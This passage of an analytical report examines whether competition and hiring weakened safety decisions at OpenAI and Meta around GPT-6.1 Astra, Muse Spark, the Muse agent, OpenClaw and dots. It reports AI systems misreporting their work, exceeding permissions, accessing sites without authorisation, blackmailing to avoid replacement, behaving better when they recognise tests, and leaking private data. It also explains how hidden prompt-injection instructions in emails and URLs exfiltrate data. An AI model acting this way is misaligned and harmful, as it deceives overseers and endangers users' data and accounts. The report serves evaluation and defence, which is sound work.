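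In OpenAI's account, each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the problem seems to have come from combining them, much as Shazeer described in model training. The account does not suggest that a few more days of the same tests would have helped. The company needed a test for flattery, or a rule that gave more weight to its human testers' judgment. OpenAI has not mentioned a rival or a deadline in explaining the decision, so the episode is better evidence of weak tests than of competitive pressure.

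### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

At the time of the flattery update, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and a poor result didn't usually stop a launch. After withdrawing the update, the company promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. Seventeen months later, it held back a major model because of such faults.

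*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model, meant for ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, wrote better than the company's previous models and could finish more difficult tasks without help. But it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also kept working without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

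OpenAI cancelled the release during a busy period. It had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, as Gangwar noted. Its developer conference was the next day, and a better model would have been welcome news there. Meta's Muse was also drawing attention. OpenAI had hired Steinberger in February, and Shazeer had announced in June that he was joining. The cancellation shows that hiring key engineers and facing strong rivals do not always lead a lab to waive its gates.

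Holding back GPT-6.1 probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company with nothing else to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and dots ran on it. Microsoft had also recently released a major product when it stopped work on Windows in 2002. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also came soon. SecureBio received it for testing four weeks after the announcement, and OpenAI released it on 17 November, seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1. A lab that releases new models every month or two can drop one without falling far behind, so a fast schedule may sometimes make caution easier.

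OpenAI also faced strong outside pressure to be cautious. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been embarrassing that week, and OpenAI might have decided differently under less pressure.

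In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, academics who welcomed the halt objected that OpenAI alone had made the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, though he noted that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

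Their concerns also apply to the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz discusses, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, and OpenAI may have had good reason to accept it. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to judge whether GPT-6.2 was more honest than GPT-6.1 or OpenAI had become more tolerant.

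## Meta's new laboratory and the launch of Muse

Meta is the largest available test of how hiring affects a lab's caution, because it changed the people running its AI work within a few months. In 2025 it recruited heavily from rivals and put Alexandr Wang of Scale AI in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The notes to an interview with Wang and Zuckerberg, Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), call this "a complete talent reboot". Meta released models before and after the change, so outsiders can compare its safety work in the two periods.

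Meta's published safety reports on its models became much longer and franker, but the company released its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026 while employees were still reporting serious security flaws. According to the New York Times, Zuckerberg decided to launch it because he feared losing ground to a 14-person start-up.

### Llama 4 as a baseline

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months before the Scale deal. The model card's short safety section described work on child safety and tests of whether the models would help someone make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Meta gave its conclusions but no scores from the weapons and cyberattack tests, so readers couldn't tell how close the models had come to being dangerous.

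Almost any later report would look good next to this one. Meta published more about safety in 2024 than in 2025. Its July 2024 paper on Llama 3 had a long chapter on safety, which included an experiment in which 62 volunteers attempted hacking tasks with and without the model's help. Part of the later improvement may therefore be a return to Meta's earlier practice.

### The Muse Spark report

Meta released Muse Spark, its first model since hiring Alexandr Wang, on 8 April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). On the same day, it replaced its safety framework with a stricter one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which added a section on loss of control, the risk that a model acts in ways its developer can't correct or monitor. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta also promised that new Safety and Preparedness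 Reports would explain "where our evaluations fell short".

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April, twenty days after the launch. The launch announcement on 8 April already referred to it, so there may have been an earlier version. If there wasn't, people used the model for almost three weeks before they could read about its tests.

In its report of more than 150 pages, Meta concluded that without safeguards the model might substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, which counts as "high risk" under its framework. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added monitoring for persistent misuse, and judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower", which allowed the release. With its safeguards on, Muse Spark refused 98.0 per cent of one set of dangerous biology requests, against 75.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The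 comparison favours Meta because it tested its own finished product but used GPT-5.4 through an API that lacks some of ChatGPT's protections.

Meta thought Muse Spark might also help well-resourced experts develop new kinds of biological weapon, but said it would assess this risk fully only when a future release required it.

Wang, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk made the main decisions about risk. Wang also led the development of Muse Spark, so one of the two people judging whether the model was safe enough had a strong interest in releasing it.

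### What the outside testers found

Apollo Research tested Muse Spark for deception and found that it recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Its written reasoning often described a scenario as an "alignment test" and sometimes mentioned Apollo by name. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than it would with real users, so good results are harder to trust.

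Meta followed this up by searching the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion. It found them in 17.6 per cent of cases on published tests and 1.0 per cent on tests it had kept private. The model may have read about the published tests during training.

Meta reported that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. The 20 include evaluations in which the model never seemed suspicious, so awareness couldn't have affected the results. Meta's detailed comparison covers about half as many, so three is a larger share than it first appears. In all three, the model behaved better when it was suspicious. When researchers asked it about charts they had removed, for example, it invented an answer 14 per cent of the time if it had voiced suspicion and 32 per cent if it hadn't. Meta warned that the two groups of cases might differ in other ways. It found almost no suspicion in its tests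 of dangerous abilities and went ahead with the release.

The company Gray Swan tested how well AI models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Of the four models compared, Muse Spark was the most vulnerable. A single attack worked 6.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the attacker could try 100 different attacks on the same target, at least one worked in 66.6 per cent of cases, compared with 21.7 per cent for Claude.

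Two of Meta's own results were as bad. One test checked whether a model keeps personal details out of settings where they don't belong. By a worst-case count, Muse Spark disclosed 78.3 per cent of those details at least once. In another test, researchers gave Muse Spark control of a fictional company's email and then threatened to replace the model or change its goals. It took a harmful action, such as blackmail, in 47.7 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

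Meta described the agent tests as a baseline for the future, because its chatbot couldn't yet act through users' connected accounts. This was a fair reason to release the chatbot despite these weaknesses, but Meta was already building a personal agent, for which all of them would matter.

### Three months later

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, covers a version that outside developers could build into their own agents. It is shorter than the first report, at just over 110 pages, and the results are much better. Lower figures are safer in every row except the last.

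| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | Best rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's hidden instructions work at the first attempt | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Hidden instructions work in a public test, AgentDojo | 11.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Model does harm to protect its goals or avoid replacement | 47.7% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Attackers talk the model out of its refusals | 25.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Model stays honest under pressure | 89.1% | 95.7% | 94.4% |

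Some figures for the original model differ from those in the April report. The largest difference is in the fourth row, where the April figure was 44.6 per cent. Meta presumably changed the test.

These improvements would matter a great deal in a personal agent. Suppose a million people use one, and each day one in a thousand of them receives an email with an attack as strong as Gray Swan's. About 61 attacks a day would succeed at the first model's rate and about three at the second's, before counting any other safeguards.

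Version 1.1 was also more capable, and Meta could no longer rule out that the model would be "high risk" in cybersecurity without safeguards. The privacy test on which Muse Spark had done badly in April doesn't appear in the July report's table of contents. Meta may have run it again without publishing the result, but readers couldn't tell whether that weakness had improved too.

Meta narrowed the gap with its rivals on AIRS-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but was still behind in July. According to the reports, Muse Spark scored 64.8 in April and the best rival 78.5. In July the scores were 77.0 and 86.0. The hiring doesn't account for all of the improvement, because Meta was also buying computing power on a huge scale. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that he had committed something like $100 billion or $200 billion before seeing the new models.

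### Did the safety habits come from Scale AI?

Both reports list teams as their authors, not individuals. The April report gives Summer Yue as its contact and cites research she published in 2025 with Scale AI. The July report gives Nathaniel Li as its contact. He was the first author of a 2024 paper, written with Yue and others, that introduced a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Meta used that test in both reports.

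Meta also used FORTRESS, a set of dangerous requests that Scale's testers helped write. The April report lists it under third-party testing, although Meta owned almost half of Scale by then. Gray Swan and Apollo were more clearly independent.

This is reasonable evidence that an acquired team can bring its safety habits with it. People who had designed tests at Scale seem to have continued that work at Meta, using many of the same tests. But two contact names aren't enough to establish who did most of the work, and the April report also cites testing tools that Meta had built before Wang arrived. Some of Meta's existing safety staff probably contributed.

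A new law explains part of the change better than the hiring does. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, the largest developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside testers. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, which Meta added to its framework three months after the Act took effect. If the Act covered Muse Spark, Meta would have had to publish something similar regardless of whom it hired.

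Unlike Llama 4, Muse Spark was also not available for the public to download. Anyone who downloads a model can train its refusals away, so a developer has less to gain from describing them. With Muse Spark, Meta kept control of the safeguards and could report how well they worked. It also had less to test, and the April report says it skipped tests in which someone retrains the model for misuse. This explanation applies mainly to Meta's most capable models, because in August it released Muse Glimmer, a group of downloadable models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026).

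Greater capability is a third explanation. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon needs more safeguards than one that clearly can't, and the developer has to show that those safeguards work. OpenAI's system cards also got longer between 2025 and 2026, without a comparable change in staff.

The law and the model's greater capability can explain why the reports exist and why they cover most of the risks they do, but they explain the level of detail less well. The law requires summaries, but Meta published pages of results in which its model came last, and even gave the model personality questionnaires. The detail is more likely due to staff who had made their careers in testing.

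Both reports judged the risk of losing control of the model to be "moderate or lower". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, was quoted in Fortune (2026) as saying that by August, AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies at least three times. He asked what made Meta think that anyone could control a more powerful system.

### From OpenClaw to Muse

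Meta based its personal agent on Steinberger's OpenClaw. Nat Friedman, whom Meta had hired in 2025 to run its AI products, tried OpenClaw early in 2026. He connected it to cameras in his home so it could check whether he was drinking enough water, and he persuaded Wang to try it. In February the team built a prototype in one or two weeks, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with Wang. The early versions ran on Anthropic's models.

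Meta could therefore build a similar product without hiring the most important engineer in this field, by copying Steinberger's idea from public code and renting a rival's model. This is evidence against the claim that a few engineers determine how fast a lab can build, at least for a first version of a product that someone else has already shown to work.

Making the agent reliable took much longer. Wang said fewer than 200 people spent the next seven months on it. They listed more than a hundred things it should be able to do, then tested and trained it on each one. The team considered safety from the start. One of two memos Friedman wrote in February was called "Trust is a Must", according to Ifeng's *汪滔交底：Muse是玩龙虾玩出来的* (2026). Also in February, Yue, the safety researcher who was later the contact for the April report, watched OpenClaw delete her emails as she tried and failed to stop it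 from her phone.

Meta could have launched a version of Muse in April but chose to wait. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, told Katie Paul of Reuters that the company had used the time to make Muse more secure. The poor April results on prompt injection would have justified the delay, although Meta hasn't said they caused it. In tests with employees, the agent sometimes ignored instructions or led people to buy from fraudulent websites.

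### The decision to launch

On 9 October the New York Times reported why Meta had stopped waiting to release Muse. Ifeng's *Meta发布AI智能体Muse* (2026) gives a detailed Chinese-language account of the article. In August, Zuckerberg called Wang and Friedman to a meeting about Instinct, a start-up whose 14 employees had made an increasingly popular personal agent. Three people who knew about the meeting said Zuckerberg was worried about losing Meta's competitive advantage and decided that Muse could be released despite the risks. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew about security problems in recent tests, including one in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission.

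A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had prompted the launch, and pointed out that the company had delayed Muse for months to get it right. But Meta could have had good reasons to wait from April to August and still have ended the delay because of a rival.

The timing may have other explanations. On 2 September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, which Wang said would help with personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Meta's annual developer conference was three weeks later. The company may have been planning a September launch anyway, in which case the meeting moved it by a few weeks at most. Neither side has given the date Meta had in mind before the meeting, which would show how much Instinct mattered.

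Even so, this is closer to direct evidence for the argument's third claim than anything known about the launches of GPT-4o or o3, because the sources describe a particular meeting, a named rival and a known fault. But all three sources are anonymous, and the company disputes what they say about the motive.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. Shah said the extra months had let the company "hit the minimum bar we needed to". That same week, employees were still reporting faults in internal posts that Paul saw. One wrote that Muse, when asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, had got round its restrictions and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. Another said Muse had stopped checking for tickets after about 15 minutes, despite being asked to watch for them. Other employees were delighted, and one called Muse "the third participant" on a honeymoon.

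Meta's engineers were already busy with other problems. Major technical and security incidents at the company had risen by 40 per cent in a year, and the time staff spent dealing with them by 70 per cent. Paul attributed the rise in incidents to AI agents and a surge in AI-written code. Some of Muse's faults may therefore have come from the way Meta now writes software rather than from competition with other labs.

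### Meta's safeguards

Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that it built the agent to be safe and private "from the ground up". Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in Meta's data centres, so a mistake by one person's agent should be less likely to affect anyone else. Users choose which accounts to connect. They can limit Muse to reading an account, or give it permission for only one task or a limited time.

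A second system, Sentinel, checks the actions Muse proposes and can allow them, block them or ask the user. Executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving everything without reading it (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with low-risk ones that the user has already authorised. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on Sentinel recognising which actions are sensitive, which may be hard when a request sounds harmless, such as one to identify toys in party pictures.

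### The mishaps after launch

By early October, people had downloaded Muse more than 6.6 million times, and 1.8 million were using it every day. The New York Times knew of only a few safety problems. In one, Muse gave a user's home address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace without permission. In another, it read a user's private messages and later brought up what it had learnt.

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described more cases in November, again citing internal posts. An employee who used Muse for fishing forecasts received the balances of two bank accounts, although he had never discussed banking with it. Others got messages about childcare they hadn't asked for and products they hadn't ordered. Employees feared that Muse was mixing up people's accounts.

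A member of Meta's AI team said that Muse had made up the content of these messages in response to built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that the random messages were confirmed as hallucinations. If so, Muse had not leaked anyone's bank balance, but a feature Meta had added to bring people back to the app was frightening some of them.

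The other serious case is still disputed. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she said she hadn't given it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default. Meta replied that users have to turn this permission on. It added that employees and the public use different versions of Muse, so employees' posts don't show how often such things happen to customers.

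Some companies have limited the damage Muse could do by denying it access. Amazon doesn't let Muse shop on its site, and JPMorgan Chase doesn't let AI agents act on customers' accounts.

### Why better reports didn't prevent the mishaps

Meta could publish careful reports on its models and still rush the launch of Muse because different people made these decisions, based on different tests. Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk applied the safety framework to Muse Spark. According to the New York Times, Zuckerberg decided when to launch the agent. Meta's framework, like OpenAI's, covers catastrophes, so a changed password falls far below its threshold.

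The faults also came from different parts of the product, and each needed a different kind of check.

| Fault | When it came to light | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a password without permission | In tests before launch | A decision to wait for a fix |
| Exposed private iCloud photos | In launch week | More tests of whether Muse gets round its restrictions |
| Gave a home address to a seller | After launch | Tests of what Muse tells strangers |
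| Invented bank balances | In November | Tests of the messages it sends unprompted |
| Mentioned a message on Signal | In November | A review of the app's phone permissions |

Better tests of Muse Spark might have helped with the third fault, since the model did badly on a privacy test in the April report. They probably wouldn't have found the last two, because the prompts and phone permissions were part of the app rather than the model. Anyone who used the app for a few weeks might have noticed these faults, so Muse's testers had less excuse for missing them than for missing a rare failure that appears only with millions of users.

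The first fault matters most to the argument about racing. Meta's tests had already found it, so the failure wasn't due to too little testing. If the anonymous sources are right, Meta launched without waiting to be sure it was fixed. Counting testing days would not reveal this kind of failure.

The new staff's effect on the launch is harder to determine. Meta had no personal agent before it hired them, so there is no earlier launch to compare. The hiring probably made Muse possible sooner, because Muse Spark let Meta stop depending on Anthropic's models. But Zuckerberg, who already led Meta before the hiring, was the one who reportedly pushed for an early launch. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Wang or Friedman did.

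## OpenAI's hire of the OpenClaw developer and the launch of dots

Meta built Muse on ideas from OpenClaw but did not employ its developer, Peter Steinberger. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026 and launched its personal agent, dots, three weeks after Muse launched. This allows a rough comparison between a lab that hired a sought-after engineer and one that didn't. OpenClaw was public from the start, so outsiders know a good deal about its safety before and after OpenAI hired him.

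### What OpenClaw does

Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, spent 13 years building a PDF software company and left it in 2023 in a deal reportedly worth €100 million. According to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026), he made the first prototype of OpenClaw in about an hour because he was annoyed that nothing like it existed. He released it in November 2025.

OpenClaw is a program that runs on the user's own computer and connects an AI model, often one rented from a lab, to the user's files, browser and accounts. The user sends a request through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and OpenClaw passes it to the model with a list of tools for tasks such as reading a file or sending an email. The model selects a tool, OpenClaw runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model marks the task complete. OpenClaw can also start this loop on a timer,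 so it can act without a request.

OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, values and limits. These limits are only requests to the model and don't disable any tool the owner has connected.

The project quickly became popular in late January 2026. By early February, more than 145,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and it had drawn 2 million visitors in one week. A star is a bookmark, so far fewer people may have been running OpenClaw. Meanwhile, Steinberger was arguing with Anthropic over the project's first name, Clawdbot, and cryptocurrency scammers briefly hijacked his accounts while he was changing it. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he came close to deleting the project. According to Roytburg, Steinberger was his own legal and security team for a program that strangers were connecting to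 their email.

### How hidden instructions work

An agent can do damage without an attacker, as when one user's OpenClaw sent hundreds of unwanted messages. Attackers can also cause damage deliberately by giving an agent hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection.

The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of an email all as text, and no label reliably prevents it from following instructions in text it was only supposed to read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email. One message looks like an invoice but also contains white text on a white background, telling the agent to find the latest bank statement and send it to another address. The model treats the hidden text as part of its task, so the agent sends the statement and shows the user only the summary.

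This theft is possible only if an assistant can access private data, read untrusted text and send messages out. OpenClaw could do all three, a combination that security researchers call the "lethal trifecta", as Mijares Torres noted. Willison, the programmer who wrote about Bun's rewrite, coined the phrase in 2025. Removing any one of these abilities would stop the theft, but an assistant that can't read email, look at websites or reply to anyone isn't very useful.

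Better models help, but not enough to rely on alone. Meta's improved model in July 2026 followed hidden instructions in only 0.3 per cent of first attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). A separate check that caught 95 per cent of the attacks that got past the model would reduce this to about 1.5 per cent. The benefit would be smaller if the check were another language model reading the same email, because the same text might fool both.

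### Exposed installations and malicious add-ons

Many OpenClaw users made an attack easier by leaving their installations reachable from the internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines, counted more than 21,000 such installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Many still required an access token, a long secret code, so an attacker could not necessarily have taken over all of them.

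Another flaw affected users who had kept their installations private. If a user clicked on a malicious link, OpenClaw's control page would connect to the attacker's server and send it the access token, which the attacker could then use to control the agent. OpenClaw's developers fixed it at the end of January, but the fix protected only people who installed the update.

People also extended OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, which anyone could publish on a site named ClawHub. The security firm Koi Security checked 2,857 skills around the start of February and found that 341, or about 12 per cent, were malicious, nearly all seemingly from one campaign. Some were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and came with instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords. Someone who installed five skills at random would have had roughly a 47 per cent chance of getting at least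 one malicious one (1 − 0.88⁵), though real users don't choose at random, and popular skills may have been safer than obscure ones.

These figures show that OpenClaw reached a large audience before anyone had built the protections that audience needed, though they do not measure how many people were harmed. OpenClaw came from a single developer rather than a lab racing a competitor. He had published an experiment, as open-source developers often do, and far more people used it than he could have expected.

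### Why OpenAI got him

By mid-February several companies wanted to hire Steinberger. Roytburg reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta contacted him personally. Steinberger said he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the project, but told Fridman he wasn't choosing an employer for the money, which is plausible after the sale of his earlier company. He wanted access to the "latest toys". He had a product idea and a large following among developers but, unlike the researchers Meta had courted in 2025, wasn't known for training models.

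OpenAI announced the hire on 15 February. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*, Sam Altman expected Steinberger's work to quickly become a core part of the company's products. OpenClaw would go to an independent foundation and stay open source, with OpenAI's support. Some users still thought Steinberger was selling out, because he had designed OpenClaw to keep personal data on people's own machines and was joining a company that would keep such data on its servers.

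The OpenClaw developer's statement on joining OpenAI was more cautious than his reputation. He said an agent for his mother would need "a much broader change", more thought about safety, and access to the newest models. He apparently didn't think OpenClaw was ready for ordinary people. This is weak evidence about how he would behave under a deadline, but it counts against the idea that OpenAI hired someone indifferent to risk.

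### OpenClaw's security after the hire

The OpenClaw project had started some security work before OpenAI hired its developer. In early February it began sending skills to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google. These scans could catch known password-stealing programs, but would do less against a skill whose harmful part was a plain-English instruction to the model.

Less than two weeks after the hire, the firm Oasis Security reported another flaw, which let any website try to connect to an OpenClaw agent running on a visitor's computer. OpenClaw didn't limit password attempts that came from the same machine, so the site could guess the agent's password at any speed. The developers released a fix within about a day. That was fast, but a project can only fix a flaw after someone finds it, and popular projects attract more people who look for flaws.

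The largest changes came at the end of August with OpenClaw 2.0. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, reports that it brought stronger sandboxing, which confines an agent to a restricted part of a computer, along with approval controls, role-based permissions, better handling of passwords and other secrets, and a record of agents' actions. By OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* release, the project's manual had separate pages on its trust boundary, roles and secrets.

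Franzen links the changes to customers, though OpenAI also paid Steinberger a salary and sponsored the project. Public interest had peaked in March and cooled substantially, and the project was now aiming at companies, which won't give an agent access to shared systems without permissions and records. A company's security department can inspect such features before the company chooses a product. Competition for these buyers may therefore have made OpenClaw safer, much as it seems to have sped up the repair of shared software flaws.

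New features also protect only the installations that use them. Each OpenClaw owner decides when to update and how much to let the agent do, so someone still running the January version in December would still have its flaws.

### Who answers for OpenClaw

The promised foundation exists. The software company Red Hat became a sponsor in September, citing governance and security (Watt, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*, 2026). Vincent Koc, who joined Steinberger early as a core maintainer, is now the foundation's chief architect (ClawBeat, *OpenClaw at one*, 2026). So the project no longer depends on a single developer or sponsor.

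Steinberger remains involved in OpenClaw, however. MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* quotes him as writing, before he joined, that OpenAI had made "strong commitments" to let him spend time on OpenClaw and was already sponsoring it. At the end of August, Franzen still described OpenClaw 2.0 as the work of Steinberger and a team of co-developers. Steinberger therefore helps to run a free product that competes with one his employer sells.

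This could affect safety in several ways. If someone finds a serious flaw in OpenClaw the day before an OpenAI launch, Steinberger may have to choose which to work on. OpenAI could also lose interest in funding OpenClaw now that it has dots. If a flaw in OpenClaw also affected dots, OpenAI might want to delay publishing the details. A delay can be justified, because attackers read such notices too, but OpenClaw's users would want someone without a stake in dots to decide how long it lasts. A foundation can guarantee that only if its rules give the decision to people OpenAI doesn't employ.

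No one is accountable to OpenClaw users as a company is to its customers. The project's licence provides the code without warranty, and users choose the model, accounts and settings themselves. Subscribers to dots have a contract with OpenAI, which runs the computers and can fix the software for everyone at once. When OpenAI hired Steinberger, he moved from a project whose users carried nearly all the risk to a company with customers, lawyers and a reputation to protect. A mistake he makes there could affect more people, but more colleagues would have a chance to catch it first.

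### The controls on dots

Each dot works from its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it after he approved. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which OpenAI published on launch day, describes a protected workspace for each dot, "Custom Rules" that let users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

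OpenClaw at the time of the hire had weaker versions of these controls, or left them to the owner.

| Control | OpenClaw in early 2026 | Dots | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | The owner's computer, unless the owner isolates it | A separate cloud computer | The agent can still reach connected accounts, and the user's laptop if the user allows it |
| Work nobody asked for | Can use whatever tools the owner connects | Background research with read-only tools | The agent still reads private data and untrusted text |
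| Actions | Depend on the owner's settings | A separate check | The check may miss a harmful action that looks routine |
| Purchases | Depend on the owner's settings | The user approves each one | The user may approve without reading |
| Who can use it | Anyone able to install it | Paying subscribers first | Subscribers may have more valuable accounts to attack |

The read-only rule is the strongest protection against hidden instructions. A dot is likely to read a lot of text unsupervised during background research, but it can't send messages, change connected apps or control a browser while doing so, so a malicious email should have no way to get data out. One possible gap is that a tool that only reads web pages can still leak data if it can open any address, because an attacker can tell the agent to put the stolen data in the address. How well the rule works therefore depends on which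 addresses the tools can reach.

If a dot reads a malicious page during research and takes notes, a hidden instruction could also survive in those notes and influence what the dot proposes the next day, when it has tools that can act. The separate check exists for that situation and has to judge whether an action fits what the user wants. This is easy for a payment to a stranger, but hard for a reply to a colleague that includes an attachment the user didn't want to send.

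OpenAI released dots first to subscribers on its Pro and Business Premium plans. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, contrasted this with Meta, which offered Muse to its enormous general audience straight away. Pro costs $200 a month, and Fried described OpenAI's early users as mostly developers, who may notice odd behaviour sooner than most people. Computing power was also a reason for the limit. Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots needed a lot of it and that a small release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used dots. A lab short of chips would have chosen the same release plan even if it didn't care about safety.

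### What OpenAI added later

OpenAI has expanded what dots can do since launch. On 13 November it gave dots belonging to American Pro subscribers a way to pay for purchases. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that the agent never sees the card details and that every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, then confirms with a method such as a fingerprint or Face ID (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

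This is probably the strongest control on dots, because no hidden instruction can supply the user's fingerprint. It may not last in its present form, as Steele reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control over purchases. Once users can authorise a whole category of spending in advance, an attacker only has to get the agent to make a purchase that fits the category.

On 2 December, nine weeks after the launch, OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to subscribers in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that dots are now on by default for Enterprise customers. Ortiz attributes the expansion to more efficient models, which fits Altman's explanation that limited computing power had held it back. The new version of the app has a page where users can watch, stop or redirect a dot's work. *Getting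 started with your dot* sets a minimum age of 18 on the Plus and Pro plans.

The same update let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords, once the user approves. If the user keeps passwords in 1Password, the model doesn't see them, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). But the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so a hidden instruction it reads before then could still make it misuse the account. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against such instructions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

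OpenAI also plans to give each dot its own email address so users can forward messages to it. Unless the company restricts who can write to these addresses, strangers could send text directly to an agent with access to someone's accounts.

OpenAI gave dots the ability to make payments and sign in while it was also increasing the number of users. Releasing these abilities in steps gave the company more time to test each one than launching everything in September would have. But the tests that mattered for a subscriber in December weren't all finished by the September launch, so the length of testing before that launch is a poor measure of how carefully OpenAI handled the product.

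### Comparing the incidents with Muse's

Ortiz writes that the launch of dots was generally well received, and she was impressed by what her own dot noticed without being asked. A good reception is weak evidence of security, since a user whose agent has leaked a file may not know about it for months.

Comparing dots with Muse by the number of known incidents would be misleading. Muse probably had far more users, since dots were at first available only on expensive plans, so it would produce more news even if both agents had the same rate of serious faults per user. Reporters also learned of many of Muse's faults from internal posts by Meta's employees, and a company whose staff leak less will look safer. A fair comparison would use incidents per million actions, with both companies counting the same kinds of incident, and would separate actions that a user had approved from those the agent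 took alone.

Other companies have also moved to limit what dots can do. Amazon, which blocked Muse from shopping on its site, was working in September to block OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot. A block would prevent dots from making mistakes on Amazon's site, regardless of OpenAI's own controls.

### Steinberger's part in dots

OpenAI didn't disclose Steinberger's exact role or start date when it hired him (Padmanabhan, 2026, *OpenAI ropes in OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger to lead personal agent push*). Ortiz reports that Samir Ahmed led the work on dots. Neither her article nor the launch reports by Fried and TechSpot mention Steinberger, so it is unknown what, if anything, he contributed to dots.

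The controls on dots closely match the weaknesses of OpenClaw, but this doesn't show that OpenClaw's developer influenced them. He may have brought the lessons with him, but Meta built similar controls for Muse without him, and by February anyone designing a personal agent could read about OpenClaw's failures in the news.

The order of events doesn't establish that he made dots less safe either. He might have pressed for a faster launch, or argued for a delay to make the product safer. He might have spent most of his time on OpenClaw, which released its biggest update four weeks before dots launched. All three possibilities are consistent with OpenAI hiring him in February and launching dots in September. Records of the design reviews would help distinguish them, especially any showing that he objected to a control or asked for one.

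### Seven and a half months

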